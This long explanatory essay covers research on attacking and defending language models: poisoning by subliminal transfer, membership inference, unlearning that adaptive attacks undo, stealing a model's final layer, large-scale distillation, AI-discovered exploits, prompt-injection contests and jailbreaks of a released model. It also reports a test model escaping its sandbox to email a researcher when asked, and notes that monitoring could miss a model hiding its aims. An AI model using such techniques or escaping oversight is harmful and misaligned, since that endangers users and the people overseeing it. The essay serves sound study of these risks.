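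An attacker might not need the original effect to be reliable. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted it into a poisoning attack that worked regardless of which models wrote the data and learned from it. The attack survived all 11 defences they tried that filter or alter the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Because it works between unrelated models, it probably relies on something other than the shared starting point in Cloud's theorem. They advise developers to inspect the finished model as well as the data.

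Older poisoning research assumes an attacker who chooses the data. For catastrophic risk, the most important difference here is that nobody has to intend any harm. Developers routinely train new models on the answers of older ones, and Cloud and colleagues argue that a misaligned older model could pass on its misalignment even after the developer had removed every visible sign of it from those answers.

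### The membership-inference test

Membership inference began as a privacy question about a single record: did this model train on it? Shokri and colleagues answered it in 2016 by training imitation models. A stronger version called LiRA, which Carlini helped to develop, applies the same idea to one record at a time:

1. The tester gives the record to the model under test and notes how confidently the model predicts it.
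2. The tester trains many reference models on similar data, some with the record and some without it.
3. Each reference model gets the same record, which produces one group of scores from models that trained on it and another from models that did not.
4. The tester fits a bell curve to each group and checks which curve better explains the score from step 1.

If *s* is that score, the last step compares two probabilities:

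$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \text{record in the training data})}{p(s \mid \text{record not in the training data})}$$

Suppose models trained on the record score 4 on average, other models score 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. A score of 3.5 gives Λ ≈ 2.7, so the score is 2.7 times as likely if the record was in the training data. A tester who started at 50% would now put the probability of membership at about 73%. Testers need the reference models because some records are easy to predict. Any model will predict a common proverb confidently, whether or not it trained on that copy.

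Training so many reference models takes a lot of compute, so researchers who studied language models mostly used weaker tests or small models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA on models with up to 1 billion parameters and trained the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack worked, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7, which means it ranked a random training item above a random outside item less than 70% of the time. This is better than guessing, but it is still weak evidence of whether any particular document was in the training data.

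Membership inference proved more useful as part of another attack. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr, Song and others generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and used membership-inference scores to pick out passages that the model had probably memorised. They confirmed hundreds, some containing people's names and contact details. If models could repeat private data, developers needed a way to remove it without retraining the whole model, which gave researchers a practical reason to work on unlearning.

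### From private records to dangerous knowledge

Unlearning a private record has a clear goal, which is a model indistinguishable from one that never trained on the record. A membership-inference test can check for a difference. Researchers who apply unlearning to catastrophic risk ask whether a developer can remove knowledge from a model about making biological or chemical weapons, or about attacking computers. If the knowledge were really gone, a jailbreak could not reveal it.

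That ideal does not carry over well, because dangerous knowledge is spread over many ordinary documents and, as Rando and colleagues point out, a language model's training data has no clear boundaries. Researchers instead test what the model can answer. In 2024 Li and colleagues, including Dan Hendrycks, published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. According to *ICCU* (2026), it has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A model that has unlearned the material should get about 25% right, the score expected from guessing among four options. It should also do as well as before on a general test such as MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects, because a model that had forgotten everything would also score about 25% on WMDP.

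Several methods brought models' scores close to 25% with little loss elsewhere. But a low score shows only that the model did not choose the right answers under the conditions of the test. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2024) tested such models the way an attacker who knew the method would, and found that the knowledge was often hidden rather than removed. Tramèr and Rando, who both co-wrote the paper, had brought the habit of adaptive testing from robustness research. Rando and colleagues later listed the study among those showing that developers had overestimated how well their defences worked.

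In 2025 Rando and colleagues explained why the problem is so hard when the attacker has the model's files. Someone attacking an image classifier can change only the input, but an attacker with the files can also change the model, and does not care if it becomes worse at everything else. A defence against the second attacker has to withstand everything the first could do and more, so Carlini's advice to alignment researchers implies that they should avoid this problem.

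The results from 2026 mostly agree. *REBEL* (2026) studied models that scored near 25% on a sample of the biology questions, and found that prompts from an automated search could still bring out knowledge the models had supposedly lost. Its attacker could not change the model. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) let its attacker change the model and tested several well-known unlearning methods, including some designed to resist retraining. None prevented a model from relearning the material once the researchers had tried enough training settings.

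*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports better results with a newer method. With a standard method, a model scored 26% on the biology questions after unlearning, 51% after brief retraining, and 63% in a heavier test. With the new method, the score in the heavier test was 36%. That is a large improvement, but the figures come from the method's developers, and the earlier study had shown that such results can depend on how many settings the attacker tries.

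Unlearning may still be worthwhile as one safeguard among several, particularly for a company that lets people use a model but keeps its weights private. The company can more easily notice a user who has to search for unusual prompts than one who asks directly. The published tests give little reason to rely on unlearning for models that anyone can download.

### Copying part of a model through its answers

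In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied small models by using algebra to solve for their parameters. A large language model has far too many parameters to copy this way, but the same approach still works on one part of it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Tramèr and others used this approach on commercial models.

To choose the next token, a language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state, whose length is the model's hidden width. The final layer then combines those numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) explains that this confines the scores to a space with only as many dimensions as the hidden width, however large the vocabulary is.

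A toy model shows how that gives the width away. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, *a* and *b*, the vocabulary has four tokens, and the final layer gives them the scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. An attacker who sends four prompts might see these scores:

| Prompt | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
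| D | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Row C is twice row A plus row B, and row D is row B minus row A. Only two rows are independent, so the table has rank 2, and every further prompt would give another combination of the same two rows. The attacker has learned the hidden width without seeing the hidden state. In general, if *H* holds the hidden states for all the prompts and *W* is the final layer, the table of scores is

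$$Q = HW, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le h,$$

where *h* is the hidden width. With enough varied prompts, the rank normally equals *h*.

Real scores contain small rounding errors, so no row is an exact combination of the others. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that measures how much each independent direction contributes to the table. The contributions drop sharply after the last true direction. For an open model called Pythia 1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the drop came almost exactly at the 2,048th direction. For another model with a width of 768, the attack gave a width of 757. The team also recovered the final layers of two of OpenAI's smaller commercial models for less than $20, apart from a change of coordinates that cannot be determined from the scores.

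This was the first attack to recover exact information of this kind from commercial language models, but it does not produce a working copy, because the final layer is useless without the many layers before it. A provider can also defend against the attack by returning text without detailed scores, which requires little understanding of machine learning. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes a less drastic defence that changes the scores slightly to disguise the rank, though this is hard to do without making the model's answers worse.

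### Weight theft and large-scale copying

People who worry about catastrophe care less about a model's exact parameters than about who gets a dangerous capability. An attacker has two better ways to get such a capability than solving for the model's final layer.

| Method | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Solving for the final layer | Queries that reveal detailed scores | The hidden width and one layer |
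| Distillation | A very large number of ordinary answers | A different model with some of the same abilities |
| Weight theft | Access to the files | The model itself |

Weight theft is the most serious of these because the thief gets the whole model at once and can retrain it outside the developer's control. The unlearning experiments suggest that a developer cannot count on removing dangerous knowledge before a theft. Robustness research is less useful for preventing theft, because protecting the weights from burglars, hackers and bribed employees is mostly ordinary security work.

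The public evidence from 2026 is about distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Companies legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, roughly 670 per account. Tramèr and colleagues had needed 650 queries in total to copy their digit-recognition model.

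In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory accusing the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said that the Chinese government was probably aware of this and that copying was at the core of the companies' strategy. According to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026), OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September.

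Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and the US government regards Chinese AI as a strategic threat, so all three have reasons to make the copying sound as serious as possible. The number of exchanges shows how much data someone collected but not how much the data improved their models. Still, the accusations come from several organisations and describe a method that is cheap and known to work, so at least one competitor has very likely used it.

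Anthropic argues that copying is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since a company that wants another model's skill at programming will collect answers about programming and has no need to collect refusals. Some of the safeguards are also separate systems that watch how people use the model, and these cannot be copied from its answers. Good behaviour is also unlikely to pass to the copy unnoticed, as a love of owls did in Cloud's experiments, because that normally required both models to have the same origin. But an unsafe copy is only as dangerous as the abilities it has acquired, and neither the advisory's account of the campaigns nor Anthropic's count of exchanges shows whether those include the ability to help make a weapon.

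The threat model from 2016 describes these campaigns well, since the attacker is still a customer who uses the service to build a substitute. The old measure of success is less suitable, because Tramèr and colleagues wanted a copy that agreed with the original on nearly all inputs, while a competitor may want only the most valuable abilities and accept differences in the rest. Query limits, which robustness researchers had suggested as a defence, are also weaker when the attacker can open thousands of accounts. According to the advisory, the companies spread their requests over several providers and resellers so that no single one would see the whole pattern.

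## Evidence from deployed systems

In November 2025 Carlini predicted that language models would soon find and exploit unknown software flaws. He had moved part of his research to this risk, so the forecast is a useful test of his judgement. His main evidence was the rapid rise in scores on CyberGym, Berkeley's collection of known flaws. Finding unknown flaws is harder because nobody can say in advance whether there is anything to find.

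### Unknown flaws in widely used software

By March 2026 Carlini was presenting new flaws that Claude had found. According to Conference Intel's *Black-hat LLMs* (2026), a summary of his talk to security practitioners, they included the first critical flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing websites. Others were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and attackers could exploit them over a network. Carlini had used a single typed command and almost no extra software. He also had hundreds more possible flaws that he had not had time to check. These are weak evidence until someone checks them, because models also produce convincing false alarms.

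In April, Carlini said in an Anthropic video promoting one of the company's projects that he had found more bugs in the previous couple of weeks than in the rest of his life. His example was a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let an attacker crash any server by sending it a few pieces of data. Willison (2026) checked the OpenBSD example and found that a fix had been published on 25 March and that the surrounding code was about 27 years old. OpenBSD listed it as a reliability fix, which is consistent with a flaw that crashes a machine without giving the attacker control of it.

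Maintainers who don't work for AI companies noticed the change too. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel as saying that AI-written security reports used to be obviously wrong but had become good about a month earlier. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Their testimony is better evidence than Carlini's that the first half of his forecast came true within months.

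### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

The second half of the forecast was about exploiting flaws, which usually takes more skill than finding them. Anthropic tested this ability on flaws in the Firefox browser that Claude Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had fixed. Opus 4.6 turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this ability as one of the main reasons Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to everyone.

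Instead of releasing Mythos publicly, Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the security company CrowdStrike, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). The arrangement, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair important software before other developers built equally capable models. Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create publicity, but he thought the caution was warranted.

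Outside tests partly support Anthropic's account. The UK AI Security Institute found a large improvement in simulated multi-step attacks, and the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models". In the same tests, however, the model could not reliably carry out attacks on well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

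A month later, a newer version completed both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it succeeded in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other, which no model had completed before. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym in Anthropic's tests, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Carlini had cited a score of 66%.

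Carlini and Milad Nasr, who had worked together on attacks against chatbots, co-wrote the study of exploits with Cheng. Their earlier skills suited the new subject. An exploit has a definite target and either works or doesn't, so researchers can measure a model's ability without agreeing on what counts as harm. Having a clear goal also makes the work easy for models. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, argued that a model can keep trying indefinitely because each attempt has a clear result.

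### Finding flaws and fixing them

These tests measured what a model could do for researchers, not how much harm criminals had done with one. Anthropic had also released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so its results may not reflect the attacks that companies faced at the time.

Carlini said in the April video that maintainers had already fixed the OpenBSD flaw and several he had found in Linux. But by July, people were struggling to check and fix all the bugs models found, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

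Such delays matter because if a defender can use a model to find a flaw, an attacker could use a similar model to find it too, and the software stays vulnerable until someone repairs it.

### The attack on HAWK

A cryptographer told Carlini that he would rather keep to his proofs than work on AI safety. Less than a year later, an AI model found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer verify who sent a message. HAWK's designers intended it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

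HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid, but nobody knew whether HAWK's grid had one that an attacker could find efficiently. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found one after about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected cost of recovering a secret key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a reduction by a factor of

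$$\frac{2^{64}}{2^{38}} = 2^{26} \approx 67 \text{ million}.$$

Larger versions were still impractical to attack, but they needed keys twice as long to regain their intended security, which removed much of HAWK's appeal. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery put no users at risk.

Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. The Anthropic researcher who supervised them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. The researcher mostly advised on organising the work and choosing software, so the most important skill came from the model.

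HAWK's designers had good reason to look for mistakes in the attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they confirmed its main result and withdrew their scheme the next day. Leiden University, where some of them work, published its own account, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The designers' confirmation makes the HAWK result one of the best-supported findings in a field where companies often test their own products.

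A second result, on the widely used cipher AES, took much longer to check. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened seven-round version. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it still requires 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages, far more than anyone could collect. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a specialist blog, described the two results as very different in quality. The model took about a week to develop the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to verify because they could run it and see whether it recovered a key.

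### A contest with 1.8 million attacks

Models have also become targets as companies give them access to email, files and payment systems. In spring 2025 Gray Swan, which Kolter and Fredrikson co-founded, held a public contest to make AI agents break their rules. One task was to get an assistant to reveal another patient's medical records. Britain's AI Security Institute sponsored the contest with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. Automated judges scored the attacks, and participants could appeal to human experts.

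*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants defeated every model on every type of task it faced. Attacks hidden in material an agent read, such as a web page, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the conversation. Gray Swan then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. Within ten attempts per task, the attacks succeeded against most models on nearly all tasks.

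A second contest, in late 2025, added the requirement that the agent's final answer hide what it had done, which many real attackers would also want. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
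| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |

The models, tasks and rules all changed between the contests, so the similar rates in the last row do not show that security stood still. Comparing models within the same contest is more informative. In the second contest, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If an attacker had 200 independent tries at 0.5% each, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%. But the risk was uneven across scenarios, and nobody got Opus 4.5 to fail in 24 of the 37 that counted towards the results.

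Unlike most real attackers, these attackers could also read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they were trying to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks of this kind. They tried 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 on other models, where the attacks worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. An attack that works on the strongest model may therefore work on many others.

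Kolter told Latent Space more broadly that most abilities improve as models get bigger, but safety traditionally has not, and developers have to train for it explicitly. The first contest supports this: GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. In the second contest, models with higher scores on difficult science questions were slightly more robust, with a correlation of −0.31 between score and attack success. With only thirteen models, that correlation could be due to chance, but the true relationship could also be fairly strong.

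Within the Claude family, larger models did resist attacks better. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku, 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus. Safety training could explain this as easily as size. Kolter's company would also benefit if better models were not automatically more robust. But Howe and colleagues had found much the same in the laboratory for models without safety training.

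Gray Swan has kept repeating the contest with newer models, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Robustness researchers had long complained that developers tested defences against old attacks, and a recurring contest with paid attackers is a practical way to address this.

### The dispute over Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 and differs mainly in its safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that a weaker model, Opus 4.8, would answer questions about cybersecurity and biology in Fable 5's place. The safeguards therefore determined whether the public got a useful assistant or a powerful tool for attackers, and evaluating them required the skills of robustness researchers.

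Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the Amazon researchers had obtained only routine defensive work that weaker public models could also do. The company added a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

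The company also conceded that it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The usual test in image research counts any wrong label as a failure. This proposal is closer to FAR.AI's view that developers can tolerate small failures if nobody can use them to cause a catastrophe. However, a company that scores jailbreaks of its own product has an incentive to score them low.

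Carlini's reported meeting with the Commerce Department, which Willison noted at the time, suggests he supported restoring access. But he was there as an Anthropic employee, so the meeting is weak evidence of his personal view. His November essay had made his support for open release conditional on what a model could help people do. That was harder to judge in the Fable 5 dispute, because it depended on how well the safeguards would hold.

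### Screening for biological misuse

According to Carlini, by November 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were both screening all or most of the traffic to their models for attempts to get help with biological weapons. The screening uses classifiers, smaller models that flag requests or answers that look dangerous. Like the spam filters that the first researchers in adversarial machine learning attacked, these classifiers have to work on text from people who may be trying to disguise it.

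Developers have to balance missed attacks against false alarms. Suppose one biology question in a million comes from someone dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of dangerous questions but also stops 1% of harmless ones. It would stop about 10,000 harmless questions for each dangerous one. Anthropic accepted false alarms of this kind when it launched Fable 5, and said it had deliberately made the classifiers stricter than would be ideal. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that reduced the number of biology-related requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The change helps students and medical staff, but the 85% figure doesn't show how well the classifiers still catch dangerous requests.

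The screening's record against attackers is harder to assess. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. It also said that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment came in a dispute about cybersecurity, and the public knows of it only through Anthropic. A lack of known disasters would also be weak evidence, since very few people may have both the wish to make a biological weapon and the laboratory skills to follow a model's advice. The best available evidence is that skilled testers kept trying and had found only narrower jailbreaks, which supports screening as one protection among several.

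### Incidents during testing

Almost all of this evidence concerns people who misuse or manipulate a model. A few incidents come closer to misalignment. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes one in which an early version of Mythos Preview, which was supposed to have no internet access, emailed the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman. Researchers had asked the model to try to escape its test environment and contact him. The incident shows that the model could escape, but not that it would have tried without being asked.

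In other cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the real internet. Any harm a model does under those conditions is hard to interpret, because the model may have believed the instructions and treated real computers as part of the exercise, or it may have noticed the mistake and carried on. Only the second would suggest misalignment, but the attack might look the same in both cases. Security researchers can establish what the model did and fix the test environment, but they would need other methods to find out why the model acted as it did.

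Anthropic's own assessments of misalignment are also limited in scope. Three days after publishing a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) corrected it to say that some passages covered only problems like those it had already seen in the model, not every future alignment risk. It also clarified that testers had attacked only one important part of its monitoring system. Because of these two limits, a model that was good at hiding its aims could go undetected.

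Anthropic has arranged for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the tests with the mistaken internet connection. METR can read transcripts from before and after the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks. Outsiders usually get much less access than this, although the investigation began with incidents that someone had noticed.

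## What is lost in the move

Robustness researchers who moved to language models gave up a problem they could state in one line. In February 2025, Rando, Carlini, Tramèr and a fourth researcher argued that the field's new problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the old ones. They warned that another decade of work might produce no meaningful progress. Rando, Carlini and Tramèr had already published attacks on language models, so they were criticising their own field.

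Rando and colleagues split the three claims into seven difficulties and looked for each one in six areas of research. Poisoning had all seven. Jailbreaks, prompt injection and unlearning had six each, models meant to resist retraining had five, and membership inference had three. They blame these difficulties on the change from narrow models to general-purpose ones, so a researcher who studies rude chatbots loses about as much as one who studies bioweapons. But people who worry about catastrophe from advanced AI can hardly avoid general-purpose models, while a robustness researcher can go back to image classifiers.

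### What counts as a successful attack

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to mislabel a photograph of a cat. The attack succeeds if

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \tfrac{8}{255} \quad \text{and} \quad f(x+\delta) \ne y,$$

where *f*(*x* + *δ*) is the label the classifier gives the altered picture and *y* is "cat". A computer can check both conditions in a fraction of a second, and two laboratories that check the same picture will agree.

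If an attacker asks a chatbot how to build a bomb, the chatbot might refuse, give a general chemistry lesson, give confident instructions that would never work, or give instructions that work. There is no formula for telling these answers apart. Rando and colleagues point out that even people have trouble, because someone without expert knowledge can't easily tell whether a bomb design is any good.

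The move also removes the limit on what an attacker may change. Image researchers needed that limit because the right label depends on the photograph. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the model answers "dog", the model has made no mistake. A chatbot should refuse to explain bomb-making whatever the prompt, so the attacker may use any prompt. The attacker can tell a story, spread the request over a long conversation or, if the model's files are public, retrain the model. But some prompts plainly shouldn't count as successful attacks. A user who types out bomb instructions and asks the chatbot to repeat them gets a harmful answer but learns nothing, and researchers have no general rule for excluding such cases.

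Most researchers now ask another language model to judge the answers. Rando and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker. An attack can confuse the judge as well as the chatbot, so that a harmful answer passes as harmless. And if a developer uses the same judge as a filter, the filter removes exactly the answers the judge would have flagged, so the defence gets a perfect score however many harmful answers the judge misses.

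*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on 6,642 chatbot answers. Across several attacks and chatbots, four widely used judges did only slightly better on average than guessing. Another automatic judge had already flagged every answer as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals. The result therefore applies to difficult cases, and judges would score better on ordinary output. But reported attack success rates depend on those difficult cases, because each answer wrongly judged harmful counts as a successful attack.

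False alarms matter most for attacks that try many times. One popular method makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and keeps the answer that looks most harmful. Suppose the chatbot never says anything harmful, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. The chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99995,$$

so the researcher would almost certainly report a successful jailbreak.

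The human labellers marked an answer as harmful if the chatbot complied with the request, even if its instructions would not work. This is a reasonable test of whether safety training succeeded, but a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because a model that gives useless advice about viruses fails the test without endangering anyone.

### Training data without clear edges

In earlier membership inference, the tester had a list of the records in the training data, and each record was distinct from the others. A language model may have learned the plot of *Harry Potter* from the novels, or from reviews, encyclopedia pages and fan discussions that repeat much of the same material, so its ability to recount the story doesn't show that it trained on the books. If one passage appears on many websites, it is also unclear what it would mean for a particular copy to be a "member".

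The tester also needs texts that the model has not seen but that resemble its training data. Developers rarely publish their training data, so some researchers have collected such texts afterwards. If those texts are all newer than the training data, an attack can score well just by telling new writing from old. Rando and colleagues say that such tests have often misled people. Even a model's official cut-off date is unreliable, because developers may add newer material in later training.

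Researchers can avoid these problems by training their own models, as Hayes and colleagues did later in 2025 with models of up to 1 billion parameters. Membership inference therefore still works as a laboratory measurement, but outsiders cannot avoid the problems when they test a commercial model, because they do not train it.

Unlearning lost its definition when its purpose changed from removing a record to removing a subject. Let *A*(*D*) be the model that results from training on data *D*, and let *U* be an unlearning method. The original goal was

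$$U\big(A(D),\, x\big) \approx A\big(D \setminus \{x\}\big),$$

where the right-hand side is a model trained without the record *x*. A developer can produce that model by retraining, so there is a correct result to compare against.

To remove knowledge of bioweapons in the same way, a developer would have to decide which documents to leave out. A virology textbook helps people develop vaccines and may also help someone make a weapon. The dangerous knowledge remains if the developer leaves out too little, and the model is no use to a vaccine researcher if they leave out too much. Training a comparison model for each possible choice would also be very expensive. Researchers therefore mostly rely on question tests, which have the weaknesses that Łucki and colleagues exposed.

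### Proofs and sanity checks

In the same month as Rando's group, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reached similar conclusions independently. Their account explains why proofs are hard to keep. Let *d*\* be the most that any permitted change to an input can alter a model's output. Calculating *d*\* exactly is usually impractical, but researchers can trap it between two numbers:

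$$d_{\text{attack}} \le d^* \le d_{\text{proof}}.$$

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst damage possible, and a certified defence gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, researchers know approximately how robust the model is.

Both numbers depend on a list of permitted changes. Without such a list, nobody can prove an upper limit, and researchers have only the attacks they have found, which can show that a language model's defence is broken but not that it is sound. The loss is smaller than it sounds, because proofs for image classifiers often left a wide gap between the two numbers, and many of the methods were too slow for large models.

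Some researchers are trying to get proofs back by choosing a list. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as

$$1 - \sup_{a \in \mathfrak{A}} \text{Risk}(a, f),$$

or one minus the risk from the worst attack *a* on model *f* in a set 𝔄 of permitted attacks. This restores the idea of a worst case, but the score says nothing about attacks outside the set.

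Schwinn and colleagues also describe the loss of a simple check on whether a test of a defence works. If an image attacker may change every pixel without limit, they can swap in a different picture, so every defence should fail. When a defence seemed to survive, researchers knew that their test was faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit on the prompt, so a failed attack no longer shows whether the test is faulty. Carlini's group had found a substitute check in 2023 by trying attacks on problems it already knew had solutions.

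### Tests that nobody can repeat

A researcher studying image models could download a published defence and attack the same model its designers had tested. But many important language models are now available only through a company's service, and the company can change them without telling anyone. Developers often patch reported jailbreaks, which protects users, but a researcher who later gets a different result can't tell whether the model or the method caused it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models partly for this reason. The researchers had also found that sending harmful requests often got their accounts suspended.

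Companies could make up for some of this by reporting results on the same tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compared seven leading models and found that nearly all their developers reported results on shared tests of ability. On shared tests of safety, security and fairness, most results were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two. The companies test these things internally, but outsiders can't compare the results. Restrictions on publishing, such as those that led Carlini to leave Google, could add to the problem.

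Even open models don't guarantee comparable results. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters against the attack that Zou's group published in 2023, changing one detail of the setup at a time.

| Change to the setup | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Different template for formatting the conversation | 85% |
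| Unusual characters allowed in the attack | 73% |
| Model's parameters stored less precisely | 71% |
| No standing instructions to the model | 47% |

A researcher who changed the template without noticing could mistake an eight-point difference for the effect of a new defence.

Small samples also add uncertainty. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 58%. Some evaluations that Beyer and colleagues cite used as few as 40 requests, which would widen the range for the same 50% result to about 34% to 66%. Researchers can fix these problems with larger collections of requests and more careful reporting, but more data will not settle what "harmful" means.

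### The case for the harder problems

Rando and colleagues also discuss reasons to think the field has lost less than they claim, or has gained something in return. One is that researchers are finally working on the right problems. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product whose attacker was limited to invisible changes. Perhaps the neat definition was possible only because the problem was artificial. Researchers could invent similar limits for chatbots, such as letting the attacker add only a short prefix to a request, but they have mostly chosen not to.

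Rando and colleagues reply that if a field cannot solve a carefully limited problem, it is unlikely to solve the unlimited version. This argument is persuasive if the defence has to come from the model alone. But the limited problem usually leaves out measures such as banning users, so a company might reduce real harm without making its model robust in the older sense.

Another argument is that forbidding something should be easier than classifying correctly. A classifier must label guacamole as guacamole and never label a cat that way, but a chatbot can refuse every request to explain how to build a bomb. However, an attacker can divide the request into harmless-looking questions and put the answers together. Some researchers hope to detect forbidden subjects in the model's internal activity before it answers. Rando and colleagues are wary because attackers got past similar detectors for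 adversarial images.

Companies may not need a perfect model if they put several safeguards around it. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same attacks. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks pass both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* therefore studies what the filters in a stack have in common as well as how good each one is. Rando and colleagues accept that layers have protected users, but they object that a complicated, secret system is hard for outsiders to test. They cite other areas of security where keeping researchers out led to serious breaches.

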